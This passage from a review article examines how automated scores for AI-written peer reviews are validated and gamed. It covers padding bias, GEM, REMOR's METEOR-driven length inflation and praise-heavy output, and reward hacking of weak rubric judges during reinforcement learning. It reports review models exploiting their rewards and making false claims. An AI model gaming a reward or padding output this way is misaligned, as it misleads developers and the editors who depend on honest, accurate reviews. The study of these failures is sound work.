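The trial matters for automated scores because developers often fit or validate them against human ratings. A score fitted to such ratings would reward padding, and checking it against more human ratings would not reveal the problem, since the raters make the same mistake. In a later summary of the trial, Goldberg and colleagues warn that the bias can distort evaluations of how well language models review. A developer who trains on a score with this bias should expect reviews to grow longer.

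It is therefore better to test for padding directly, by lengthening reviews in the same way and scoring both versions. The result depends on the kind of padding. With Taechoyotin and Acuna's measure, empty sentences would lower the aspect scores, because these are shares of the review's sentences, but a copied abstract would probably raise the component that measures word overlap with the manuscript. A developer who tested only empty sentences would conclude that the score was safe from padding.

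### Agreement with experts

Researchers usually validate a score by comparing it with expert ratings. For *RottenReviews*, Ebrahimi and colleagues collected ratings of 753 reviews of 200 papers, 50 each from ICLR, NeurIPS, the *Semantic Web Journal* and F1000Research, a publisher with open peer review. Eighteen graduate students in AI and related fields rated the reviews on 13 dimensions, including overall quality from 0 to 100. Three language models then rated the same reviews.

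They measured agreement with Kendall's τ. Ignoring ties, this is the chance that two raters put a random pair of reviews in the same order, minus the chance that they put them in opposite orders. *PeeriScope*, a later paper by Ebrahimi, Sadeghian and colleagues on the same annotations, gives the correlations for every dimension. GPT-4o, the best of the three models overall, reached 0.48 on comprehensiveness, 0.41 on actionability and 0.36 on overall quality, but only 0.16 on fairness and 0.12 on factuality.

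A τ of 0.36 means that GPT-4o ordered about 68% of pairs as the annotators did. Agreement between people is also low. In the NeurIPS study by Goldberg and colleagues, two evaluators who ranked the same two reviews disagreed 28–32% of the time, which corresponds to a τ of roughly 0.4. The comparison is rough because the studies differ in their raters, reviews and handling of ties, but it suggests that human disagreement, and not only the model, limits how high such a correlation can go.

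Ebrahimi and colleagues trained small statistical models on simple features such as length, number of questions, politeness and readability. Linear regression and a random forest both reached correlations above 0.45 with the human ratings of overall quality, higher than GPT-4o or an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model fine-tuned on the annotations. Length alone had a correlation of 0.51, so counting words would have done better on this check than any of the language models.

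Some of that correlation must be legitimate, because a longer review has room for more comments. But the annotators saw only the title and abstract of each paper, so they could do little to check whether a criticism was true. Their factuality ratings still correlated with length at 0.35, which suggests that they took length as a sign of accuracy. The language models saw only the title and abstract too, so their low agreement on factuality is almost no evidence of how well a judge with the full paper would do. GPT-4o is also an old model by now.

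A developer should check whether the score agrees with human ratings more closely than a word count does, and whether any agreement remains among reviews of similar length. The developer should also say whose ratings they used. *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge* (Narayanan, 2026) compared one judge's scores for 1,600 machine-written summaries with two sets of human ratings. The correlations were 0.43–0.61 with three experts and 0.03–0.07 with five crowdworkers, although each panel's averaged ratings were reliable. Editors and reviewers already differ about what a review is for, so a score that agrees with one group may well disagree with the other.

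### Agreement between judges

Because experts are expensive, papers on review models often report how well several automated judgements agree with each other. They usually use the intraclass correlation coefficient, which is close to 1 when scores differ much more between reviews than between judgements of the same review. *TreeReview* (2025) presents a system that reviews a paper by answering a tree of questions, and reports a coefficient of 0.96 with Gemini-2.5-Pro scoring each review three times. *EGTR-Review* (Qiu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports 0.91 among three judges from different companies.

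These figures show that the scores are consistent, but not that they measure what they should. Three judges that only counted words would have a coefficient of 1. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that the models' preferences may still affect the scores, and they added human evaluation for that reason. The coefficient also depends on the sample of reviews. It rises when the sample mixes very weak reviews with very strong ones, whereas the reviews in a GRPO group all come from the same model and may be hard to tell apart.

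Studies in other fields have compared how well language models agree with each other and with people. *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026) had three language models and three people rate legal reasoning about human rights cases. On comprehensiveness, the models agreed with each other far more than the people did (0.41 against 0.09 on Krippendorff's α, where 1 is perfect agreement). Yet each model's correlation with the average human rating was only 0.16–0.33. These low correlations may partly reflect the human ratings, since an average of people who barely agree is a poor target. In *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (2026), all four language-model judges were more lenient than the stricter of the clinicians who rated the same 50 answers. Adding judges cancels out errors in different directions but not an error that all the judges share.

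Consistency is still worth checking, because a judge that gives the same review a 4 and then a 7 adds noise to every update.

### Resistance to manipulation

A score can measure how much a review reveals about what another reviewer wrote, instead of asking a judge for an opinion. *Benchmarking LLMs Judgments with No Gold Standard* (Xu, Lu and colleagues, 2025) introduced such a score, the Generative Estimator for Mutual Information (GEM). GEM needs a human review of the same paper for comparison, but that review does not have to be especially good.

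The method has three steps. A language model first rewrites both reviews as summaries in a standard style, so that shared phrasing or tone cannot help. A second model then computes how probable the reference review y is, word by word, both on its own and after reading the candidate review x. The score is the gain in log probability:

GEM(x, y) = log Pr(y | x) − log Pr(y)

A variant, GEM-S, includes the paper's abstract in both terms, so a review earns nothing for repeating what the abstract already gives away.

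In the medical scans example, suppose a second reviewer also noticed the leaked test data. Given only the abstract, the model might assign the second review a log probability of −300. Adding Review A might raise that to −280, while adding Review B instead might raise it only to −298. Review A then scores 20 and Review B scores 2. If the second reviewer had missed the leak, Review A would have scored almost nothing for finding it.

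Xu and colleagues tested the scores on human reviews of 300 ICLR 2023 papers. They damaged the reviews in three ways that should lower a score, and altered them in three ways that should not raise it. For comparison, they had GPT-4o rate the same reviews directly. The table gives the change in average score, in standard deviations:

| Change to the review | GPT-4o as judge | GEM | GEM-S |
|---|---|---|---|
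| Delete every other sentence | −1.29 | −0.40 | −0.41 |
| Delete, then have GPT-4o fill the gaps | −0.42 | −0.31 | −0.21 |
| Replace with a review written from the abstract alone | +0.72 | −0.19 | −0.57 |
| Rephrase with GPT-4o | +0.19 | −0.06 | −0.05 |
| Rephrase with Llama 3.1 | +0.10 | −0.11 | −0.11 |
| Add meaningless sentences | +0.11 | −0.06 | −0.07 |

GPT-4o was more sensitive than GEM and GEM-S to missing sentences. But rephrasing and padding both raised its scores, and it rated reviews that another model had invented from the abstract above reviews by people who had read the paper. Training a model to maximise GPT-4o's scores would therefore do little to reward reading beyond the abstract. GEM and GEM-S scores fell in all six cases, and fell less for the harmless changes than for the damaging ones.

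Choosing a score only by its agreement with human grades would have meant choosing GPT-4o's ratings, which was the wrong choice. On about 180 student reviews that an instructor had graded, GPT-4o's ratings had a rank correlation of 0.54 with the grades, compared with 0.48 for GEM-S and 0.43 for GEM.

Xu and colleagues also used the scores to rank language models as reviewers, in a benchmark called GRE-bench. Several large models beat the human average on GEM, and on GEM-S with the abstract. When the researchers also gave the scoring model a summary of the strengths and weaknesses stated by the papers' authors, the human reviewers came first. They hypothesise that models repeat the limitations that authors admit to, while people leave them out, which fits the results. The change in ranking shows that a claim to beat human reviewers can depend heavily on what the score leaves out.

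GEM has weaknesses of its own. If the reference reviews came from a language model, the score would favour that model, as Xu and colleagues point out. A review can also score higher by repeating another reviewer's mistake. *Let's Measure Information Step-by-Step* (2025), which develops a related score, found that it held up under attacks that reduced language-model judges to chance, but acknowledges that the score measures information shared with peers, not correctness. The attacks on GEM, rephrasing and padding, were also fixed in advance, so they don't test how the score would hold up under reinforcement learning, which would adapt to whatever it rewarded.

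### An order of tests

It makes sense to run the tests that need no experts first, since they can rule out a score cheaply.

1. Score the same reviews several times, including several reviews of one paper by the model that is about to be trained. If the order keeps changing, the updates will be mostly noise, and the developer should average several judgements or ask narrower questions.
2. Pad and reword human reviews. If padding raises the score, training will produce longer reviews, so the developer needs to change the score or limit the length beforehand. If rewording raises it, the early gains will be polish. Converting every review to a standard style before scoring, as GEM does, may help.
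3. Delete sentences, and substitute reviews written from the abstract alone. A score that does not fall is not measuring engagement with the paper, and no adjustment to the training will fix that. The judge needs the full text or the rubric needs different criteria.
4. Compare the score with ratings by experts who have read the papers, among reviews of similar length. If only some components disagree with the experts, the developer can drop those from the reward. If the total does, there is nothing worth optimising.
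5. Have the untrained model write a hundred reviews of each of a few papers, and ask experts to read the ones with the highest scores. This is best-of-n sampling used as a test, and it is the only step here that looks at reviews selected for their score. If the winners are worse than typical reviews from the same model, reinforcement learning will very likely make the problem larger.

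## Training a review model to raise the score

Taechoyotin and Acuna trained two review models, REMOR-U (uniform) and REMOR-H (human-aligned), on the same papers and from the same starting point. Only the weights in the reward differ. REMOR-U's reward weights its nine parts equally, while REMOR-H's reward uses weights fitted to people's votes. On the conference papers that supplied the training data, each model scored more than twice the human average on its own reward. Yet Taechoyotin and Acuna found REMOR-H's reviews long, redundant and hard to follow.

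### From conference reviews to two models

The researchers started with 16,800 reviews of about 5,500 papers submitted to ICLR between 2017 and 2020, and extracted the full text of each paper. They then used Claude Sonnet 3.7, a commercial model from Anthropic, to generate a reasoning trace for each review, so that their model would learn to reason about a paper before reviewing it.

Taechoyotin and Acuna trained only on the top tenth of the reviews, about 1,700, chosen by the uniform score itself. That score is the sum of the eight aspect scores and METEOR, which here measures word overlap between the review and the manuscript. They report that "high-quality samples" worked best in preliminary runs, but they defined quality by this same score. The selection favours reviewers who packed several kinds of comment into each sentence over those who made one point at a time. It probably also favours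 short reviews, because an average over three sentences is more likely to be extreme by chance than an average over thirty.

Taechoyotin and Acuna started with a small, 7-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1. Three passes of SFT over the selected reviews took six and a half hours on two GPUs. GRPO took about 100 hours for a single pass of 864 updates. They limited the input to 12,288 tokens (words or pieces of words), so the model may not see all of a long manuscript. They limited the output to 4,096 tokens and report no other limit on its length.

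They scored the results on the ICLR papers and on a second set from NeurIPS 2019 and ACL 2017, a computational linguistics conference:

| Reviews by | Uniform score, ICLR | Uniform score, second set | Human-aligned score, ICLR | Human-aligned score, second set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human reviewers | 1.654 | 1.762 | 0.285 | 0.306 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 1.445 | 1.443 | 0.384 | 0.398 |
| Starting model | 1.317 | 1.616 | 0.283 | 0.529 |
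| Model after SFT | 2.349 | 1.953 | 0.276 | 0.478 |
| REMOR-U | 3.884 | 3.292 | 0.470 | 0.731 |
| REMOR-H | 2.614 | 2.667 | 0.670 | 1.438 |

The ICLR averages cover 5,500 papers, the size of the whole dataset, so they apparently include the papers used in training. The second set is the better test of whether the gains carry over to new papers, and they mostly do. REMOR-U scores 2.3 times the human average on the ICLR papers and 1.9 times on the second set, while REMOR-H, measured on its own score, goes from 2.4 times the human average to 4.7 times.

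Part of REMOR-U's lead comes from imitation alone. After SFT on the top tenth, and before reinforcement learning, the model scored 0.695 points above the human average on the ICLR papers, which is 31% of its final lead. Reinforcement learning with GRPO added the remaining 1.535 points.

### Where the uniform score rose

Taechoyotin and Acuna report the average for each part of the score, which shows where the 2.23-point lead came from. The last two columns below are calculated from their averages for the ICLR papers and do not appear in their paper.

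| Part of the score | Human reviewers | Model after SFT | REMOR-U | REMOR-U minus human | Share of the lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Praise | 0.129 | 0.263 | 0.605 | +0.476 | 21% |
| Importance and relevance | 0.118 | 0.277 | 0.564 | +0.446 | 20% |
| Results and discussion | 0.193 | 0.330 | 0.594 | +0.401 | 18% |
| Suggestions and solutions | 0.175 | 0.233 | 0.548 | +0.373 | 17% |
| Materials and methods | 0.558 | 0.776 | 0.794 | +0.236 | 11% |
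| Presentation and reporting | 0.189 | 0.164 | 0.322 | +0.133 | 6% |
| Criticism | 0.212 | 0.231 | 0.310 | +0.098 | 4% |
| Examples | 0.051 | 0.053 | 0.112 | +0.061 | 3% |
| METEOR | 0.026 | 0.022 | 0.034 | +0.008 | under 1% |

Praise rose the most, by nearly five times as much as criticism. Human reviewers wrote about five sentences with criticism for every three with praise, while REMOR-U wrote almost two with praise for every one with criticism. The project started from the complaint that AI reviews are shallow and "overpraising", yet REMOR-U put praise in 61% of its sentences, compared with 22% for Claude Sonnet 3.7.

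REMOR-U did correct Sonnet's lack of criticism. Only 6% of Sonnet's sentences contained criticism, against 31% of REMOR-U's and 21% of the human reviewers', so by this count REMOR-U was more critical than people. On the second set, its criticism was again well above the human level (0.273 against 0.161). Importance replaced praise as the largest gain there, followed by results and methods, and criticism made up 7% of the lead.

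REMOR-U's sentences carried 3.8 labels on average, compared with 1.6 for the human reviewers' sentences. This may be partly because its sentences make more points, but all-purpose sentences like those in the invented Review B would also raise the average. They would also explain why praise and importance increased so much, since a few words of either can be added to almost any sentence without removing its other labels.

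### Weights from 130 votes

For REMOR-H, Taechoyotin and Acuna wanted the weights to reflect what people value in a review. They had votes from their earlier project, MAMORX, in which several AI agents examine different aspects of a paper. Users had compared pairs of reviews, some by people and some by AI systems, and voted for the one with higher overall quality or declared a tie.

The standard way to turn such votes into weights is the Bradley–Terry model. It gives each review a strength *s*, here a weighted sum of the nine measures, and assumes that review A beats review B with probability

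1 / (1 + e^(−(s_A − s_B)))

Fitting the model means finding the weights that best predict the votes. When Taechoyotin and Acuna did this, several weights came out negative, including those for criticism (−0.20) and examples (−0.74). They judged that this made no sense and tried variants, among them an adapted model that handles ties and allows no negative weights. They rescaled each set of weights to add up to nine, and tested how well it predicted the votes with cross-validation, which fits the weights on part of the data and tests them on the rest. The adapted model did best, with an F1 of 0.57 on 130 comparisons:

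| Way of fitting the weights | Criticism | Suggestions | METEOR | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adapted Bradley–Terry (the one they used) | 0.01 | 0.16 | 8.67 | 0.57 |
| Adapted Bradley–Terry, scaled | 0.01 | 0.99 | 7.42 | 0.47 |
| Optimisation, no penalty on large weights | 1.50 | 0.79 | 3.63 | 0.46 |
| Optimisation, with penalty | 1.41 | 0.83 | 3.70 | 0.44 |
| Bradley–Terry, cross-validated | 0.01 | 0.68 | 3.96 | 0.41 |
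| Bradley–Terry | 0.66 | 1.54 | 2.34 | 0.33 |

In the chosen version, METEOR has a weight of 8.67 out of a total of nine. Suggestions have 0.16, importance has 0.11, and the other six aspects have 0.01 each. Taechoyotin and Acuna added this 0.01 minimum so that no aspect would drop out.

The six fits give only mixed support to Taechoyotin and Acuna's conclusion that people do not favour criticism, which they attribute to people perceiving it as negative. Both optimisation methods gave criticism the second-largest weight, after METEOR. The 0.66 in the plain Bradley–Terry row is an artefact of the rescaling, which moved the lowest weight to zero and so turned −0.20 into a positive number. With 130 votes and nine weights to estimate, the estimated preference for criticism depends on how one fits the model. All six fits give METEOR the largest weight, but the size of that weight varies by a factor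 of nearly four.

METEOR might also predict votes without measuring review quality well. It rises with length, and Goldberg and colleagues showed that people give padded reviews higher marks. The systems in the comparison may also matter, because Taechoyotin and Acuna report that people prefer reviews from agent-based systems to human ones. On their second set of papers, two such systems, MAMORX and MARG-S, scored 0.067 and 0.050 on METEOR, above the human reviewers' 0.029, but 0.054 and 0.027 on criticism, below the human reviewers' 0.161. If voters liked these systems for any reason, such as detail or tidy formatting, a regression would show that METEOR predicts votes and that criticism has no benefit. None of the six fits used word count alone as a baseline, so it is hard to know how much METEOR adds to it.

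Even so, there is good support elsewhere for the idea that authors mark down critical reviews of their own work. At NeurIPS 2022, Goldberg and colleagues asked authors to rate the reviews of their own papers. On a seven-point scale, authors rated reviews that recommended rejection 1.4 points lower than those that recommended acceptance. The gap remained after the researchers controlled for the reviews' length and for their quality as rated by people who had not written the papers. A reward fitted to authors' votes would therefore teach a review model to recommend acceptance. The usual remedy for a faulty list of principles is to ask people what they want, but here what people want conflicts with the purpose of the review, because an editor needs to know about a fatal flaw even if the author dislikes hearing about it.

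As expected from the weights, REMOR-H's criticism on the ICLR papers fell during training, from 0.231 after SFT to 0.169, which is below the human reviewers' 0.212.

### Why METEOR favours long reviews

Banerjee and Lavie (2005), in *METEOR*, designed the measure to compare a machine's translation of a sentence with a human translation of the same sentence. The program pairs up words in the two texts, using each word at most once and accepting shared stems and synonyms as matches. It then calculates precision P, the share of the translation's words that have a match, and recall R, the share of the reference's words that have one, and combines them:

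F = 10PR / (R + 9P)

A further penalty can reduce the result by up to half when matches are scattered instead of in continuous runs. The calculations below leave out this penalty.

The formula puts most of the weight on recall because a good translation should cover everything in the original. Two translations of a sentence are also about equally long. Neither assumption holds in REMOR's reward, which replaces the translation with the review and the reference with the whole manuscript. A manuscript is longer than its review, and a review that covered everything in it would be more or less a copy.

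Suppose a review has L words, the manuscript has N words and m of them match. Then P = m/L and R = m/N, and the formula simplifies to

F = 10m / (L + 9N)

Because a manuscript is much longer than a review, METEOR's denominator is nearly constant. The score is therefore little more than a count of how many of the manuscript's words appear in the review.

For a 6,000-word manuscript, a 300-word review with 80% precision has 240 matching words and scores 2,400 / 54,300, or about 0.04. A 1,500-word review with the same precision has 1,200 matching words and scores 12,000 / 55,500, or about 0.22. The second review scores about five times as high only because it is longer.

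Adding filler carries little penalty. An extra word adds 1 to the denominator, and 10 to the numerator if it matches, so it raises the expected score whenever its chance of matching exceeds F/10. That threshold is 0.4% for the 300-word review and only 2.2% for the 1,500-word review. Words like "the" and "of" easily exceed it, because the manuscript contains hundreds of unmatched instances of them. The penalty for scattered matches does not discourage padding either, because a passage copied word for word from the manuscript is one continuous run.

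Under the uniform reward, lengthening a review from 300 to 1,500 words adds 0.17 points, which is small compared with REMOR-U's total of 3.884. Under the human-aligned reward, the same change adds about 1.5 points because METEOR has a weight of 8.67. The eight aspects together can add at most 0.33 points, and only if every sentence has every label, so about 260 extra words would add as much as raising all eight aspects from zero to their maximum. The longest review in a GRPO group of four will therefore usually have the largest advantage, whatever the others contain.

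Taechoyotin and Acuna's averages are consistent with this. On the ICLR papers, METEOR averaged 0.026 for human reviews and 0.063 for REMOR-H's. Multiplied by 8.67, the difference accounts for 0.32 of REMOR-H's 0.385-point lead, or about five sixths. On the second set, the averages were 0.029 and 0.152, and the difference accounts for 94% of the lead. Unless the penalties for scattered matches were very different, REMOR-H's reviews in the second set matched roughly five times as many of the manuscript's words as the human reviews did.

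After reading the reviews, Taechoyotin and Acuna described REMOR-H's as "too long and redundant" and blamed an excessive focus on METEOR, a diagnosis the formula supports. They judged REMOR-U the better reviewer, even though REMOR-H's human-aligned score on the second set was about twice REMOR-U's. This fits the usual pattern of reward hacking, although the evidence for the drop in quality is the developers' own impression.

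In *No Metrics Are Perfect*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2018) had already tried METEOR as the reward for a model that wrote short stories about sequences of five photographs. The model's average METEOR score rose to 40.2 out of 100, compared with about 35 for the best systems in their comparison, but its stories turned into strings such as "They were to be a of the." The model had apparently learned that common words match something in almost any reference story. The other automated measures fell sharply, so anyone tracking them could have noticed the problem.

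REMOR-H's reviews stayed readable by comparison. Its training started from a large pretrained model that was already fluent, and 864 updates may have been too few to undo that fluency. Garbled output is easy to spot, but a fluent review that is four times too long could pass for a thorough one.

### Reading the reviews

Neither reward depends on whether the review's statements are true. A false criticism that uses the paper's own vocabulary scores as well as a true one, even on METEOR.

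Taechoyotin and Acuna print a few sample reviews, chosen because the human reviewer and the model scored very differently on the same paper. In one case REMOR-U scored high and the human reviewer low. From the details, the paper is evidently the one by Honda, Akita and colleagues (2019), in *Graph Residual Flow for Molecular Graph Generation*, on a method for generating molecules called GRF. Comparing the review with the public version of the paper turns up three problems:

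- REMOR-U calls one dataset, ZINC-250k, "not very challenging compared to QM9", the other dataset. The opposite is true. Molecules in ZINC-250k have up to 38 atoms, not counting hydrogen, and nine types of atom, against nine atoms and four types in QM9. GRF also did worse on it, producing valid molecules 73.4% of the time instead of 84.5%.
- REMOR-U asks the authors to explain why GRF has lower variance than other methods, and says they state this several times. Honda and colleagues do not claim it anywhere, and their tables give standard deviations only for GRF.
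- REMOR-U places the theoretical results, including Theorem 1, in Section 3.1. That section describes the set-up, and the theorem comes in Section 3.3.

The version submitted to ICLR may have differed slightly, which could explain the section number and perhaps the variance, but it is unlikely to have made ZINC-250k the easier dataset. The review also doesn't mention that GRF keeps producing the same molecules, which is the most obvious weakness in the results and one that Honda and colleagues admit. On ZINC-250k, only 53.7% of its valid molecules were unique, compared with 94.8% for GraphNVP, the earlier method it was meant to improve on.

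The mistaken remark about ZINC-250k illustrates what the uniform score rewards. The sentence first calls the results unconvincing, then interesting and potentially useful for further research. It could plausibly receive labels for criticism, praise, results and importance, and the false comparison in the middle does not lower its score. The low-scoring human review of the same paper explains, mostly correctly, how GraphNVP updates one row of a matrix at a time. It does so in several plain sentences, each of which probably received only one label.

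Punctuation may also have affected the scores. The high-scoring human review and the high-scoring REMOR-U review are both lists whose items mostly lack full stops, whereas the low-scoring human review is ordinary prose. If the program that counts sentences relies on full stops, it could count a whole list as one sentence, which could then collect most of the eight labels. This is only a guess, since a low-scoring REMOR-U sample also uses lists, but it would be easy to test by adding the full stops and rescoring the reviews.

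That low-scoring sample is a review of a paper on predicting how fluids move. It gives the method a name but spells it two ways, lists three supposedly different abbreviations of which two are the same, and reports improvements of 26% and 83% over the baselines. The human reviewer found the improvement slight, noted that an existing method did better in one figure, and asked whether the model could handle starting conditions it had not seen in training. REMOR-U's complaints are about dense tables and sections that could be more concise.

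One of the REMOR-H samples has the same gap in depth but no obvious falsehood. The paper under review is about recognising inputs unlike the training data, and the human reviewer found that its training objective was missing a term. Without that term, the network could set its uncertainty to zero and ignore the quantity the method relies on. The REMOR-H review contained a comment that the method was somewhat incremental, a request for more experiments with other models and datasets, and criticism of the writing.

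The other REMOR-H sample is better. It reviews a paper that appears to be *A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks* (2019), which modifies the maps that show which parts of an image influenced a classifier. The review correctly explains that the method removes irrelevant features by making the possible labels compete. Its request for a comparison with other ways of evaluating such maps is reasonable, but it repeats the request in nearly the same words and twice calls the modification interesting. This repetition may be what Taechoyotin and Acuna meant by "redundant".

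A handful of samples chosen for contrast show that a review can contain a false claim and still count as a success under the score, but they cannot show how often REMOR's reviews contain false claims.

### The case for REMOR

Taechoyotin and Acuna claim less than the word "superhuman" suggests. They say the best human and AI reviews are comparable, and that REMOR's advantage is in avoiding the long tail of poor human reviews. On the uniform score, REMOR-U had the highest average and a very low variance. A few human reviews also scored around four, but most scored far lower. This consistency would appeal to anyone who has received a dismissive two-line review. REMOR also takes about a minute per paper, compared with 20 to 30 minutes for multi-agent systems.

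The argument assumes that the reviews in the low-scoring tail are poor. Some surely are, since a review with no suggestions and no discussion of the methods will score low and probably deserves to. But the human review of the GRF paper is also in that tail, and it shows more understanding of the method than the review that outscored it. The low variance in REMOR-U's scores could mean that it is reliably good, or that it has learned one template and applies it to every paper.

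The REMOR researchers also deserve credit for how they chose between the models. REMOR-H was trained on the "human-aligned" reward and scored highest on it by a wide margin, but after reading the reviews they preferred REMOR-U and explained why. They believe that higher uniform scores go with better reviews, but they want a comparison with human judgements to confirm this. They list the small number of votes and the lack of direct human feedback on the results among the study's limitations, and they call for a blinded evaluation by experts.

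Wu and colleagues describe REMOR less carefully in their later survey of the field, writing that it learns to produce reviews "better aligned with nuanced human preferences". Nobody had asked people whether they preferred REMOR's reviews. The only data on human preferences were 130 votes on other systems' reviews, and REMOR's developers used them only in the reward for the model they liked less.

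### Adding figures and novelty to the reward

In *REM-CTX*, Taechoyotin and Acuna (2026) kept the uniform score and added rewards for using information from beyond the manuscript's text. They trained Qwen3-8B, an open-weight model with 8 billion parameters, and gave it two extra documents with each manuscript. Claude Sonnet 4 wrote the first, a description of the figures. Language models wrote the second, an assessment of the manuscript's novelty, after searching a database for similar articles and comparing them with the manuscript.

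For each document, a classifier labels every sentence of the review as relevant to it or not, and as consistent with it or not. The reward is

(relevant sentences that are consistent with the document) / (all relevant sentences)

and a review with no relevant sentences gets zero. There is also a reward for writing out the reasoning in the right format, and all the parts have equal weight.

Giving zero to a review that ignores the figures sensibly pushes the model to mention them. But a single sentence that repeats something from the description earns the full mark of 1, and further sentences can never raise the mark. Suppose a review has three sentences about novelty. Two agree with the assessment, and the third objects that a supposedly similar article solves a different problem. The reward is 0.67, and deleting the objection raises it to 1, even if the objection is right. The reward measures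 agreement with another model's opinion, as judged by classifiers with F1 scores of 0.69 for figures and 0.66 for novelty.

Taechoyotin and Acuna compared REM-CTX with six other systems on 234 papers from computer science, biology and the physical sciences, and REM-CTX had the highest total quality score. They do not describe a separate set of training papers, so it is unclear how many of the 234 were new to the model. Within that total, the systems built on Claude Sonnet 4.5, a larger commercial model, tended to score highest for criticism, examples, methods and suggestions, but had the lowest scores for praise, importance, presentation and results. An editor who wanted reviews to identify flaws and suggest fixes might well rank those systems above REM-CTX.

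It is doubtful whether the two new rewards did what they were meant to do. Taechoyotin and Acuna compared the full system with versions that left out one reward or both:

| Version | Agreement with figure description | Agreement with novelty assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Both rewards | 0.60 | 0.56 |
| Figure reward only | 0.56 | 0.52 |
| Novelty reward only | 0.58 | 0.52 |
| Neither reward | 0.54 | 0.58 |

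They conclude that each reward improves its own target. For figures the evidence is weak, since the version with only the novelty reward agreed with the figure description slightly more than the version with only the figure reward. For novelty the results are inconsistent with this conclusion, because agreement was highest in the version with neither reward. They also describe the comparison inconsistently, saying in one place that they trained all four versions under identical conditions and in another that they only removed the extra documents from the input, without retraining. If they didn't retrain, the comparison measures the effect of the documents, not the rewards.

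The untrained Qwen3-8B also agreed with the novelty assessments more than REM-CTX did, apparently because it mostly summarised what it had read. When Taechoyotin and Acuna counted REM-CTX's reasoning along with its final review, the difference disappeared. They infer that REM-CTX takes in the assessment while reasoning and then writes a more critical review that may conflict with it, which would mean that the better behaviour received the lower score.

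Taechoyotin and Acuna found that criticism was the only part of the reward that fell over seven passes through the training data. It correlated negatively with most of the other parts, including praise, importance, results and agreement with the novelty assessment. They interpret this as the model giving up criticism to gain elsewhere. An equal-weight reward allows this because a point gained on praise offsets a point lost on criticism.

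The correlations are weaker evidence than they look because they compare averages across training passes. Any measure that drifts down over seven passes will correlate negatively with any measure that drifts up, even if raising one does not lower the other within a review. Criticism also rose during REMOR-U's training, from 0.231 after SFT to 0.310, so the total can rise without criticism falling. REMOR-U had first learned to imitate human reviews, and its reward gave no credit for agreeing with a supplied opinion. Either difference might explain the contrast, but no experiment has tested them separately.

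Taechoyotin and Acuna suggest that future work group the parts of the reward. A developer could, for instance, put praise and importance in one group and criticism and suggestions in another, and require progress in both. This would stop a model from making up for lost criticism with extra praise, but the model could still raise its criticism score with vague or false complaints.

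## Judge errors and gaps in the rubric

A judge that reads the paper and applies a rubric can check whether a review is right, which REMOR's rewards could not. But the judge can misapply the rubric, and the rubric can omit something essential, so the score can still rise without the reviews getting better.

*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud et al., 2026) is the most detailed attempt to separate judge errors from gaps in the rubric. Mahmoud and colleagues trained models to answer medical and scientific questions. They did not test peer reviews, but they used GRPO and weighted rubrics, as a developer of a review model might. The same faults could therefore well appear in reviewing, though probably at different rates.

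### Two training judges and a panel

Mahmoud and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open-weight model with 7 billion parameters. Language models wrote a rubric for each question, and the reward was the weighted share of criteria that a judge marked as met. The researchers ran the training four times, using a weak judge (GPT-4o-mini) and a strong one (GPT-OSS-120B) in both medicine and science, and kept everything else the same. The strong judge costs much more to run, which is partly why developers still train with weak ones.

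The weak judge's mistakes were mostly to give credit wrongly. Before training, in science, it credited 19.8% of the criteria that most of a reference panel rejected, and rejected only 4.4% of those that most of the panel accepted. The strong judge's figures were 5.5% and 2.4%. Wrongly given credit is more dangerous in training than wrongly withheld credit, because it rewards the model for something it did not do.

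The panel consisted of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, and was not used in training. It marked the answers with the same rubrics as the training judge, so any difference in the marks came from the judging. It also compared the trained model's answers with the original model's without the rubric. If the panel preferred the trained model with the rubric but the original without it, better judging alone could not fix the problem.

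### The exploitation rate

A model in training can learn to answer better and to exploit its judge at the same time. To tell these apart, Mahmoud and colleagues saved a copy of the model, called a checkpoint, every 25 steps and had each copy answer the same 300 questions per field. They then looked only at criteria that the training judge credited at one checkpoint but had not credited at the checkpoint before. The exploitation rate is

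(weight of newly credited criteria that the whole panel rejects) / (weight of all newly credited criteria)

Here is an invented case, using the earlier rubric for the paper on medical scans:

| Criterion | Weight | Training judge, previous checkpoint | Training judge, now | Panel members rejecting it now |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Points out that test scans appear in the training data | 1.0 | not met | met | 3 of 3 |
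| Proposes a specific remedy | 0.7 | not met | met | 2 of 3 |
| Compares the program with the closest earlier method | 0.3 | not met | met | 0 of 3 |
| Explains that the leak inflates the reported accuracy | 0.7 | met | met | 3 of 3 |

The new credit has a total weight of 2.0, and all three panel members reject 1.0 of it, so the exploitation rate is 50%. The calculation excludes the last row because the judge made that mistake earlier. The remedy counts as new credit but not as an error, because one panel member accepted it. Requiring all three votes to reject a criterion makes the measure cautious, since the rate would be 85% if two were enough.

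These are the rates for the four runs:

| Field | Weak judge | Strong judge |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | rose from 39% to 65% | 15–21%, no upward trend |
| Science | rose from 63% to 75% | 19–28%, no upward trend |

By the end of the medical run with the weak judge, the panel unanimously rejected about two thirds of what the judge newly counted as progress. This rate covers only new credit, not the total reward, and mistakes will make up a larger share of new credit once a model has made the easy improvements. The answers did improve at first, with the panel's score rising from 0.25 to 0.38 in the first 250 steps. It then levelled off and slipped to 0.36 by step 450, while the training judge's score kept climbing.

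Even the starting rate of 39% is high for a judge that wrongly credited only about 10% of medical criteria before training. This is probably because new credit tends to come from borderline answers, where a judge is most often wrong.

Using larger models, with 14 and 32 billion parameters, did not help. The exploitation rate in medicine again started near 39% and rose by about 25 points. The researchers also scored the 7-billion-parameter models on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with rubrics written by doctors. The model trained with the weak judge peaked at 0.293 after 200 steps and fell to 0.277 by step 450, while the model trained with the strong judge reached 0.316.

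Mahmoud and colleagues trained each configuration only once, so chance could explain some of the differences between runs. It is unlikely to explain the main pattern, because Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, found the same pattern in a different family of models at three sizes. They also trained with GPT-4o-mini as the judge, and used Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the stronger judge. For their largest medical model, Sonnet's score peaked at 31% around step 240 and then declined, while GPT-4o-mini's rose to 72%. Late in training, about 40% of all criteria were credited by GPT-4o-mini but not by Sonnet. Yang and colleagues argue that Sonnet being stricter cannot alone explain this, since a fixed difference in strictness would keep the two scores a constant distance apart.

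### Three recurring mistakes

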